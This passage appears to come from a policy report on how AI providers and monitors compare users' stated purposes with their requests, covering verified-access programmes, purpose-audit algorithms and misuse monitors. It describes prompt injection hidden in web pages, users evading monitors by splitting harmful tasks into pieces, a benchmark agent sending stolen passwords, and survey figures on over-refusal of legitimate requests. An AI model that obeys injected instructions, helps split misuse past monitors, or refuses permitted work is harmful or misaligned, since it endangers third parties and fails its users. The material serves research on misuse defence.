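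The exporter could also require the operator to vet its own customers, as BIS has already done in a related setting. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case review of licences to send certain chips, including the H200, to China. To qualify, exporters had to meet conditions including customer checks and safeguards on remote access. Under a vetting requirement, the company that deals with the users would check them, but it also earns money from every user it accepts.

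BIS has relied less on exporters' judgement in places where it thinks diversion is a particular risk. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies based in the United States. Officials can therefore examine a sale even if the exporter has noticed nothing wrong. However, an honest data centre operator in Malaysia now has to wait for a licence because of its location, whatever purpose it has stated.

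A true statement about a data centre's customers can also become false later. The November rule covers this by requiring a licence for later transfers and changes of use, including when a data centre that had no Chinese customers starts to serve them above the threshold. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence. The exporter may not hear about such a change unless the contract requires the operator to report it. The exporter can also ask about customers when the operator orders more chips or requests repairs. For example, an operator that wants another 2,000 chips should be able to show who is using the 2,000 it already has.

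## How AI providers use stated purposes in their rules and access decisions

An AI company usually knows less about its customers' plans than an exporter does. It answers most requests within seconds, many users never mention a purpose, and officials have no goods to inspect afterwards. Its rules still depend on purpose, because the same answer can help one person protect a computer system and another break into it.

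### Purpose in a usage policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026. It applies to anyone who sends requests to its Claude models, directly or through another company's product. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, partly by adding examples for the longer, more independent tasks Claude now carries out.

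Some bans apply whatever the user's purpose. A novelist may not use Claude to write sexually explicit scenes, even if the literary purpose is sincere. The policy also lists no exception for a scientist who wants to make a virus spread more easily to study it.

Other bans apply only to certain purposes. For example, users may not unmask the person behind an anonymous account in order to harass, monitor or harm that person. Someone who wants to know who is sending them threats may ask for the same search as a stalker.

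Many rules depend on the user's role or on another person's permission. The policy prohibits monitoring someone's communications without their consent, but it allows fraud checks that the account holder has agreed to. If a business uses Claude to recommend a dose of medicine to a patient, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the patient receives it. A question about the right dose for a 70-kilogram adult could come from a pharmacist who will check the answer, or from a website that will send the answer straight to a patient.

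The clearest rule of this kind covers security testing and depends on who owns the system or has authorised the test. Users may also work within an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

Suppose a user asks for a script that tries 500 common passwords on a company's login page. The policy allows this if the company has hired the user to test the page, and forbids it if the user is a former employee with a grudge. The tester and the former employee could type the same prompt, including a claim to have permission.

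Anthropic can see the prompt and the earlier conversation, but not the testing contract. It could ask the user to prove they control the website by placing a code on it, as some other online services do. But an outside tester might not control the site, and a junior administrator who does may lack the authority to approve an attack. The check doesn't help with private network addresses, because many networks use the same ones.

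An AI provider can run a *verified-access programme*, in which it relaxes its safeguards for applicants whose identity and work it has reviewed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that leading AI companies were converging on limiting access to their models with the strongest hacking skills to selected users. This gives the companies a say in which defenders can use the best tools.

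### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Security teams can use Claude to review code and patch known flaws without joining any programme. They may need to join one when Claude's safeguards block riskier work, such as confirming that an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) works. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026.

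| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and writing the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
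| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team applicants must support their description with evidence. A testing firm can show, for example, that it holds a recognised accreditation or has recently been credited with finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with suitable certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers links to public registers and certificate issuers, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

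Most of this evidence is a costly signal in Spence's sense. A firm that already does the work can gather it in an afternoon, while an impostor would have to wait a year and recruit two qualified testers, or forge the documents. The evidence is less useful for screening out a real testing firm that also takes criminal work.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, and must name the activities they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. The second requirement resembles how the European Union asks people who want explosives precursors whether a weaker product would be enough. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

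Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. Under the main arrangement, its own staff must operate Claude and give clients only the finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic would not know the people writing those prompts, and the approved firm's purpose would be a poor guide to theirs.

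An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October, lists reasons an organisation might not get access. One is that its main business is not defensive. Another is that it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. An applicant can therefore describe its own purpose truthfully and still be a risk because of what its customers might do.

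Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review what automated systems flag. Some organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without letting Anthropic keep their data. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service still deal with Anthropic. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, for example, they apply to Anthropic and must turn on data sharing with it for each model they use.

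Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September 2 letter that its recipient published, predates the three tiers. It granted access "limited to the use cases you described in your submission", and Anthropic reserved the right to revoke or narrow that access if the recipient's activity fell outside those use cases.

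That condition lets Anthropic compare later requests with the purpose recorded in the application. But according to the letter, dual-use security work would also no longer be blocked by default across the whole account. The safeguards therefore seem to have allowed a broad category of work, while the applicant had permission only for the part described in the application. Monitoring would have to catch any unblocked work outside that description.

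Applicants have a reason to describe their work broadly, since fewer of their requests will then fall outside the stated purpose. "Testing the security of our systems" would cover almost any attack on almost any machine, so mismatches would be rare. A mismatch would be more informative if the description were narrow, such as "testing our payment app for login flaws", but an honest team would go beyond that description as soon as it started testing another app.

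Some limits apply to every member. The September letter kept the blocks on ransomware and on tools for stealing data in bulk. The current programme forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), and any request with a stated malicious intent. Stating a bad purpose therefore has more effect than stating a good one, because a member who announces a plan to blackmail a hospital loses the benefit of being verified, but an applicant who says they want to protect a hospital must still qualify.

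### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is part of its security suite, Daybreak. OpenAI offers two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and normally only organisations can get it.

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they want to do. It then weighs the intended use, identity checks, the risks, and how much the applicant could improve cybersecurity more widely. Because of the last factor, even a truthful applicant with a small private project may have a weaker case than a company that protects thousands of others.

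Individuals must be at least 18 and protect their accounts with a physical security key. According to OpenAI, they can lose approval if they no longer have a qualifying key, even if their work has not changed. The key requirement makes it harder for a thief to take over a trusted account, but it does not stop the account's owner from misusing it.

More capable models require more trust. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several models, but in early December 2026 the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept their standard safeguards unless the customer had Daybreak Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber model requires further approval. Reduced refusals are off by default, so approved customers must also enable them.

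OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy treats dual-use work as abuse when the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation, or goes beyond the authorisation they have. For example, someone hired to test a website who reads its customers' messages out of curiosity has exceeded their authorisation, even if they mean no harm.

Authorisation is harder to track when an AI agent does the work, because one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions. An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a program or command. OpenAI's guide *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to review each proposed tool call against the approved scope before it runs. It also advises them to deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or risky ones until a person approves them, and block sensitive actions if the review system is unavailable.

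Suppose a contract allows an agent to test three servers. On the second, it finds a saved password for a fourth server and proposes to log in. This fits the purpose of the test because it might help show how far an intruder could get, but the reviewer should deny it because the contract does not cover the fourth server. If the agent instead finds that another company shares one of the three servers, the reviewer should pause the test and ask someone who can interpret the contract.

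The customer has the contract, so it can make this comparison better than OpenAI can. But a dishonest customer can write a false scope or skip the review, so OpenAI's advice is most useful for keeping an honest customer's agent within scope. OpenAI also tells customers to separately limit which files and networks an agent can reach, in case the reviewer makes a mistake.

### Life sciences programmes

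OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a biology research purpose that is consistent with their institution's mission. A children's hospital that wants to develop a vaccine would easily meet this requirement, while a furniture company with the same plan would have to explain its interest in vaccines. This check takes place before anyone sends a prompt, so it cannot show whether a hospital scientist's later question is for the vaccine.

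Customers may use the programme only for the activities in their approved application. They must tell OpenAI in writing if the information in it changes, and failing to do so is a material breach of the agreement, as is giving false information. The duty to update addresses one of the most common innocent causes of a mismatch, an out-of-date statement of purpose. Even a laboratory that changes projects and forgets to report it is in breach.

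OpenAI also expects customers to help monitor for misuse. The terms refer to a named person who oversees access and watches for insider threats, and customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

OpenAI controls access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research, through a separate programme. OpenAI asks on its *Request access* form, under the heading "beneficial use", whether an organisation does legitimate scientific research. Applicants verify their organisation and describe their research and intended use, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and the Research tier is for frontier biology.

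Discovery users have less capable models but face stricter monitoring than Research users. Moving from Discovery to Research requires an additional review, so OpenAI appears to monitor organisations less closely after reviewing them more thoroughly. That is reasonable if the review is a good guide to how an organisation's staff will behave, but risky if it mainly establishes that the organisation is real.

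Anthropic's usage policy lists a Life Sciences Verification Program with its own eligibility criteria. Anthropic also told applicants for its 2026 rare disease research grants that projects likely to run into its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. Approval in one field does not carry over to another. For example, members of the Cyber Verification Program are still subject to the normal biology safeguards. This makes sense because experience defending networks is not a reason to trust someone with questions about biological viruses.

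### What happens after a flag

The mildest consequence is that the user does not get the full answer. Anthropic's safeguards may block or limit a response as the model produces it, but its policy says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". That caution is sensible when misuse is rare. OpenAI may also send the request to a fallback model, presumably one less useful to an attacker.

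OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its cyber models if suspicious activity on its API, the service through which developers connect their software to the company's models, passes certain thresholds. If a customer's software attaches a separate identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation.

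If a company has 300 engineers and no identifiers for individual users, one person's strange requests could therefore stop everyone's work. In the threshold formula, this multiplies $c$, the harm from acting against a legitimate user, by perhaps several hundred. Identifiers prevent most of that harm, but they show only who sent a request, not why.

Customers who think OpenAI has limited their access by mistake can ask support to restore it before a seven-day period ends. But if an individual fails identity verification for Daybreak and remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

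In its September letter, Anthropic offered approved users a form for reporting false positives. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and keep any lower tier they qualified for in the meantime. Under all these procedures, the company that made the decision also handles the complaint.

Anthropic can also warn users, slow down their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic takes enforcement action for reasons ranging from breaking the usage policy to using Claude from an unsupported country, so the total does not show how many people had lied about a purpose. It also does not show how many bans were mistakes.

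### What remains on trust

Verified-access programmes collect much better evidence about people and organisations than about individual requests.

| Question | Evidence the provider may have | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the applicant? | Photo ID or a business registration | That the same person is using the account later |
| Does the applicant do this kind of work? | Accreditations, certificates, published research | That future work will resemble past work |
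| Is the account secure? | A physical security key, or automatic limits on access credentials | Controls that an organisation only attests to, such as background checks |
| Did the system's owner approve the test? | A general confirmation that someone with authority approves every test | Each individual approval |
| Why did the user send this prompt? | The description in the application, and the user's other requests | Most of the answer |

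Suppose a tester at an approved security firm spends a Saturday looking for ways into a former employer's network. The tester's identity, job and security key are all genuine, and the requests look much like those from an ordinary working day. The case resembles Van Buren's search of the police database. The target is the only sign of misuse, and Anthropic or OpenAI would need to see the firm's contracts to know that nobody had approved testing it.

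Verification still makes misuse less attractive. Someone who has provided a passport is easier to trace and cannot replace a banned account as easily as someone who signed up with a new email address. Misuse should therefore be less common among verified members than among the general public, but it could do more damage when it happens because members face weaker safeguards.

A lower base rate also makes each later flag less reliable, as it did on the invented service. Flags on members could be even less reliable, because security professionals have legitimate reasons to ask for things that look like attacks. A provider that has vetted its members well therefore has more reason to ask for the test's written authorisation before suspending anyone.

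## How an AI system could compare a purpose with requested actions

An AI provider that approves an applicant has a description of the applicant's work and may soon receive thousands of requests from them. Staff could not compare every request with the description by hand, but a language model can read both and judge whether the described work explains the request. It could do the same when an ordinary user mentions a purpose in conversation.

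A full check would need five steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the purpose | An application, operator instructions or the conversation | A short statement of the purpose, with its source and date |
| Predict actions | That statement, and knowledge of the trade | The actions that someone with this purpose would plausibly take |
| Label the request | The request and the predicted actions | Explained, unexplained or contradicted, with a reason |
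| Accumulate evidence | All the labels so far | A running estimate of the chance of misuse |
| Respond | The estimate, and the cost of each kind of mistake | An answer, a question to the user, a score or a referral to a human reviewer |

A purpose stated in an application that staff have reviewed deserves more trust than one mentioned in a chat. Operator instructions, which a company writes when it builds a product on an AI model, describe what the product is for but not what a particular user wants. If nobody has stated a purpose, the system should record that rather than guess, because a guess could produce mismatches with something the user never said.

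Before reading a request, a system can list the actions it expects from someone with the stated purpose. This helps because a language model asked whether a request *could* serve a purpose can usually think of some way, so almost everything would count as explained. The list may leave out legitimate steps, so the system can reasonably respond to an unlisted request by asking what someone with this purpose would need it for, and whether something less sensitive would do.

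Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe a design that covers several of these steps. At the start of a session, it converts the user's declared intent into a vector $e_0$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. At each turn $t$ it converts a summary of the conversation into another vector, $e_t$, and measures the drift between them as a cosine distance:

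$$S_1(t)=1-\cos(e_0,e_t)$$

The drift is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The system combines the drift with measures of how much sensitive information has built up and whether the model is refusing less often. If the combined score passes a threshold, the system can warn the user, slow the session down, log it for an audit or apply stricter rules.

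Measuring how far apart two requests are in meaning is a poor substitute for labelling each request. A user who asks about tax and then about soup has changed the subject without doing anything suspicious. Someone who asks about a former tenant's deposit and then about her daily movements is still asking about the same person, but the second request may be a sign of misuse. The system has to judge whether the new request would help with the stated purpose.

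### Testing actions against the best plan

Under the planning definition introduced with the physician's referral, an action "helps with" a purpose only if it belongs to a best plan for that purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, turns that definition into an algorithm for checking a log of someone's actions.

The auditor first builds a Markov decision process for the stated purpose and works out $V^*(q)$, the value of the best plan from each state $q$. The value of taking action $a$ in that state and then following the best plan is

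$$Q^*(q,a)=r(q,a)+\gamma\sum_{q'}t(q,a)(q')\,V^*(q')$$

The algorithm then goes through the log. An action fails if $Q^*(q,a)$ is less than $V^*(q)$, because the person could have served the purpose better by doing something else. It also fails if $Q^*(q,a)$ is zero or less and the person could have stopped.

In the model of the physician's choices, a diagnosis is worth 12 points. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the X-ray shows the problem plainly, diagnosing it at once is worth 12. Sending the record to the physician's own practice first delays the diagnosis and is worth only $0.9\times12=10.8$, so sending it fails the test. If the X-ray is unclear, the practice has an 80% chance of making a diagnosis possible. Sending the record is then worth $0.9\times0.8\times12=8.64$, while stopping is worth nothing, so sending it passes, even if the physician wanted only the fee.

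The algorithm can also test a log against a forbidden purpose. If no good plan for making a profit includes the physician's actions, the auditor can rule out profit as the motive. When time is short, Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only actions that fit the forbidden purpose and no allowed one. An AI system could similarly ask whether the stated purpose explains a request and what harmful purpose the request would serve.

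The definition depends on the plan, whether or not it works, and most people seem to agree. In a survey of 187 people, Tschantz and colleagues described a hospital that let its staff share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for treatment. When a case worker shared the record to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the case worker wanted only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had broken it. However, respondents knew what the case worker was planning, which an auditor has to infer.

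An observer can sometimes infer part of a plan from behaviour. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, gives the example of an advertising network that promises not to use visitors' gender for marketing. One advert scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everyone. A network that did not know a visitor's gender would show the third advert, because either of the others would average only 6. If the network keeps showing women and men the adverts that each group prefers, it is probably using their gender. An auditor who sees only the third advert can conclude that the network's behaviour is consistent with its promise, but not how it made its choices.

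### Why honest people fail the test

A test against the best plan fails anyone who falls short of it, however narrowly. The physician who sends the record needlessly scores 10.8 out of 12 and fails, just as one who scored 0 would. Tschantz and colleagues accept that the test will flag honest people who plan imperfectly, and suggest that these false positives show where someone could plan better. A hospital might find that useful for its staff, but chatbot users who ask for things in an inefficient order have not asked for feedback on their planning.

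People with unusual methods can fail the audit even if they plan well, because the auditor's model may leave out what they value. In the X-ray model, the auditor assumes that a second opinion does not improve a diagnosis, so a cautious physician who wanted one would fail until the auditor changed that assumption.

A second purpose can have the same effect. For example, a man from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. Driving is cheaper than flying, but he only has time for both if he flies. An auditor who knows only about the lecture will wonder why he didn't drive to Washington. An AI system that knows only one of a user's purposes can likewise see a mismatch that the other purpose would explain.

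The method also needs a complete model of what the person could have done. Tschantz and colleagues tried it on a simplified problem about when a physician may read patients' records. With about 16,000 states, a single check took up to 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time. Faster computers would help, but nobody has a list of all the states a conversation about a deposit could be in.

A more forgiving approach is to estimate how likely each possible purpose is. Tschantz and colleagues compare their work with research by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who use a similar model to find the most likely explanation for a series of actions. In such methods, a detour makes a purpose less probable without always ruling it out. A language model can do this informally by estimating how often people with the stated purpose would make a particular request and how often misusers would. Dividing one estimate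 by the other gives a likelihood ratio, though the estimates may be poor for a trade the model knows little about.

### Checks that trust the user and suspect the agent

Developers already use language models to check whether actions serve a purpose, but mainly to protect users from their own AI agents. An agent reading a web page may obey an instruction hidden there, such as one to send its notes to a stranger, as if the user had written it. This is called *prompt injection*.

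*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that checks whether each step helps with something the user requested. A language model extracts instructions from every message and adds the user's to a list of tasks. It then scores each instruction from other sources, and each of the agent's planned actions, from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each task. If an action's scores are all zero, the system blocks it and reminds the agent of what the user wanted.

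Actions that help indirectly can still get credit. If a user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score because it is a necessary step. If the user wants to share a budget with colleagues, searching recent files gets a medium score because it is a sensible way to look for the budget, even if the search fails. An email to Bob gets no credit when the user asked for one to Alice.

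Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source set of safeguards for agents, includes a similar tool called *AlignmentCheck*. It compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective throughout a task, so it can detect a gradual change of goal that no single step would reveal.

Both systems treat the user's purpose as the standard for judging everything else. Task Shield adds each new message from the user to its list of tasks without checking it. If a landlord asked for help returning a deposit and then asked for the former tenant's daily timetable, Task Shield would add finding the timetable as a second task and allow a search for it. This is right for a tool that protects the landlord from hidden instructions, but it doesn't protect the tenant from the landlord.

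A misuse check could keep the method of extracting instructions, the allowance for intermediate steps and the record of where each instruction came from. But it would have to treat the stated purpose as a claim and test later requests against that claim, without automatically adding those requests to the purpose. People change their plans, so the user should be able to add a purpose, and the system should record when they added it and judge whether it is plausible.

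The threshold would also have to be stricter. Task Shield allows anything that contributes even slightly, which makes sense when the instructions it has to block come from strangers. A landlord could say that a timetable would help him catch the tenant at home. This contributes a little to returning the deposit, so the system should also check whether he needs the timetable.

Giving feedback to a user is also riskier than giving it to an agent. Task Shield tells the agent which step failed and why, so that the agent can correct itself. The same explanation would help an honest user, but a dishonest one could use it to invent a more convincing purpose.

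### A landlord asks about a former tenant

Suppose a landlord tells an AI assistant that he wants to return a former tenant's deposit. The assistant can search the web and his email. He asks it for her forwarding address, then her daily schedule, then the name of her child's school.

The system records the landlord's purpose as returning a deposit and notes that his word is the only evidence for it. It predicts that he will want to check the lease, work out any deductions for damage, find the tenant's address or bank details, and write a covering letter.

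The forwarding address is on this list, so the stated purpose explains why the landlord would ask for it. The purpose doesn't explain the timetable or the school, but asking for them doesn't contradict it, because he could want to return a deposit and also have another reason for asking. A request to keep the tenant from finding out that he was looking for her would come close to contradicting the purpose, since she has to hear from him to get her money.

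The system can combine the evidence from successive requests. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who state this purpose are really trying to track a former tenant, and the rest are honest landlords. Everyone in both groups asks for the address, so that request has a likelihood ratio of 1. The timetable is requested by 20% of the trackers and 0.5% of the honest landlords, a ratio of 40. Among those who ask for the timetable, 30% of the trackers and 3% of the honest landlords then ask about the school, a ratio of 10.

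| Request | Label | A possible innocent reason | Chance that he is tracking her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding address | Explained | He wants to post a cheque | 0.1% |
| Daily timetable | Unexplained | He wants to deliver the cheque when she is at home | 4% |
| Child's school | Unexplained | He found the child's schoolbooks in the flat | 29% |

A real system would have to estimate these figures, and its answer would depend heavily on them. The ratio for the school applies only to people who have already asked for the timetable, because the two requests are not independent. For example, a landlord who hopes to hand over the cheque at the school gate might make both.

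Neither piece of information about her routine is very sensitive alone, since many people could find out where a child goes to school. Mishra and colleagues use the term "aggregation leakage" for harmless facts that together make it possible to identify or target someone. Counting personal details isn't enough to detect it. In test sessions that Mishra and colleagues generated, a program that looked for names and places could find more of them in harmless questions about Marie Curie than in questions that built up a profile of an invented target. The stated purpose helps to distinguish these cases, because a student needs facts about Marie Curie's life to write an essay about her.

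Before answering the request for the timetable, the assistant could ask, "How are you planning to get the money to her?" If the landlord says by post or bank transfer, he needs neither the timetable nor the school. If he wants to hand it over in person, he needs one appointment she has agreed to. He can mention any schoolbooks he has found in the same message. His answer shows what he needs, so the assistant can decline to look for the rest without deciding whether he is honest.

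The landlord's answer would not settle what he intends to do, because a stalker could also answer "by post" and keep the address, which the assistant may have provided before anything looked wrong. When he made the first request, the assistant could have responded more safely by drafting a message to the tenant's email address or phone number, asking how she would like to receive the money. The landlord could still return the deposit, and she could decide what to tell him. If she has blocked his messages, a letting agent or solicitor could contact her.

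The appropriate response depends on how much it would harm an honest landlord. Declining to find a timetable would hardly inconvenience him, while finding it for a stalker could lead to violence, so the assistant should decline even if the chance of misuse is only 4%. Suspending the user's account when that chance is 29% would be a mistake about seven times in ten.

An assistant that refused outright at the first sensitive request would be wrong even more often. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a survey of 95 people in which 66.3% said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The survey also gave examples of requests that look the same whatever the motive. In one, a user asks for common gaslighting tactics and says they want to know whether they are being gaslit. A manipulator could send the same message, and comparing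 its stated purpose with its request would reveal no mismatch.

### How much of the conversation to examine

A system that examined each of the landlord's messages separately would miss most of the evidence, because the request for the school looks worse after the request for the timetable. *TRACE* (2026), a set of rules for scoring whole conversations, includes a check for a harmful direction that is apparent from the messages together but not from any single one. It also warns against raising the score merely because a topic is sensitive, or lowering it because the user gives an academic or journalistic reason.

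Examining only the last few messages is cheaper, but a patient misuser can space out the requests. Rereading the whole conversation at every turn avoids this and becomes slow as the conversation grows. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, propose a middle course in which a small neural network keeps a running state and updates it after each message:

$$h_t=\mathrm{RNN}(h_{t-1},e_t)$$

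Here $e_t$ represents the new message and $h_t$ the network's state after processing it. The network learns how much of the old state to keep. It adds less than 20 milliseconds of delay, so it could run on every message. But its state consists of 2,048 numbers, and a human reviewer could not tell from them that the landlord had asked for a timetable he didn't need. A provider could use a network like this to select conversations and a language model to explain what is wrong with them.

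A long history also makes it tempting to flag someone too early. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 artificial records of agents at work and, in the harmful ones, marked when the harm began and ended. In one record, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. When a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, most of the badly timed flags came early, often on preparatory steps. Treating the landlord's request for an address as proof of stalking would be a similar mistake.

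### Whether to judge words or actions

A purpose check has to get the purpose from the user's words, but it can compare that purpose with either the user's requests or the AI agent's actions. The requests are available sooner, but the actions show what is about to happen, including anything the user did not ask for.

The choice between judging intent and judging actions matters most when someone other than the user has misled the agent. Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor that judged the intent behind the conversation did little better than chance at detecting prompt injection, while one that judged the agent's actions detected nearly all of it. When the user had the harmful goal, the two monitors detected the misuse about equally well, though the one that judged actions timed its flags better.

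A misuse check should also record who proposed each action. If the landlord says only "get this deposit back to her" and the agent decides to look up her timetable, the agent has planned badly, but the landlord has done nothing suspicious. The system should still block the search but not count it as evidence against him.

### General models and knowledge of the trade

A general model may know enough about deposits to see that a landlord doesn't need a timetable, but much less about how a specialist laboratory orders supplies, in which case it would label honest requests as unexplained. A provider can help by giving the model a description of the trade, the approved scope of a project or examples of normal requests.

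Past requests are one source of such examples. Agrawal and colleagues' proposal for Hippocratic databases included a check that flags a request if it is unlike earlier ones with the same stated purpose. Such a check is easy to keep up to date, but Tschantz and colleagues point out that it can avoid false positives only if the allowed behaviour is limited or follows a pattern the system can recognise. For example, it would probably flag the first person to use a new method.

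Experts can also work out a rule in advance. In their study of access to patients' records, Tschantz and colleagues compared reading one patient's record with studying general medical literature, which helps a physician treat everyone. If the physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the patient, some of their models justified reading the record only if it improved that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. They suggest a simple rule based on this result: physicians should not read a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to need their care. An AI system could apply such a rule without solving the underlying model, and staff could read the rule and object if it was wrong.

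### The privacy price of a longer memory

A user can avoid a check that covers only one conversation by starting another. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful questions across a user's separate conversations. Even this monitor often missed users who split a harmful task into small pieces. Such users can also send some of the pieces to another company's model, so one provider's records may never contain the whole pattern.

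To connect the landlord's request for an address in March with his request for a school in May, the provider would have to keep both and link them to him. It would also keep whatever he asked in between about his health, marriage or debts. Thieves could steal those records, courts could demand them, and curious employees could read them. The records would also describe the tenant, who never agreed to the provider's terms. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, calling a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

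A provider that retains less customer data can check each request more strictly. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI adds checks for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain. These checks can block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. The customer gets more privacy but may face more interruptions, and a single request provides less context for telling an honest user from a dishonest one.

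Another compromise is to delete the text and keep only the labels, such as "unexplained request for a private person's whereabouts", for a limited time. This would protect most of what the landlord said, since most of his requests would have no such label. But if he later appealed against a suspension, neither he nor a reviewer could check the conversation to see whether the label was fair. The provider could instead keep the text of flagged requests until the appeal deadline passed, and delete the rest when each session ended.

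## How reliably AI systems recognise a mismatch

No published study appears to have directly tested whether an AI system can tell when a user's requests do not fit their stated purpose. The closest is *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), in which a language model compares an AI agent's actions with the user's stated objective. An action counts as misaligned if it contradicts the objective or pursues an unrelated goal, but not if it is an indirect step needed to achieve the objective. Checking a user's requests against their stated purpose requires the same distinctions. However, the paper tests for mistakes by the agent and assumes that the user's objective is genuine.

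Other studies cover parts of the question and involve three separate abilities. The example of the landlord who says he wants to return a former tenant's deposit illustrates all three.

| Ability | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a contradiction | He asks for help to keep her from learning that he is looking for her | The purpose and the request, and enough sense to see that they conflict |
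| Judging an unexplained request | He asks for her daily timetable | Knowledge of what returning a deposit involves |
| Detecting a false purpose that fits | He asks only for her address, but plans to wait outside her home | Usually, evidence from outside the conversation |

An AI system could be good at noticing when requested actions contradict the stated purpose but very bad at detecting when that purpose is false. A single accuracy figure for "detecting misuse" is therefore a poor guide to how well a purpose check would work.

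### Noticing a contradiction

The most relevant evidence on contradictions comes from a study of scientific misconduct. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, tested eight models on 1,350 research requests. 1,080 sought help with misconduct, such as inventing data, and 270 sought legitimate help in the same situations. Many of the improper requests conflict with the ordinary purpose of the task. For example, a methods section should tell readers how the researchers did the study, so a request to leave out that some images were synthetic conflicts with that purpose.

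When asked whether fulfilling a request would involve misconduct, the models answered yes for 92% of the improper requests, and for 91% of the versions that mentioned the misconduct least openly. They also answered yes for about 1 in 4 of the legitimate requests. A "yes" was therefore less than four times as likely for an improper request as for a legitimate one, which is a low ratio for a check on rare misuse. Giving the models a list of research integrity principles did not help them tell the two kinds of request apart.

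The legitimate requests were hard cases, because each came from the same scenario as four improper ones. The models would probably misjudge fewer everyday requests, such as checking a bibliography. But a purpose check would mostly matter for the hard cases, since everyday requests don't need one.

Two studies varied users' stated motives while keeping the request the same or nearly so. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same queries with no motive, a benign motive or a malicious one. In one pair, a user wanted classic jokes either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to offend particular groups. On 45 queries that looked harmless by themselves, the models often complied when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. On 440 queries that looked harmful by themselves, the models refused more often overall, but the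 motive still affected their responses.

These models clearly took the stated motive into account. However, every malicious user in the test admitted their intent, which few real misusers would do. The results show how models respond to admitted malice, but are weak evidence that models would notice when a later request conflicts with a respectable stated purpose.

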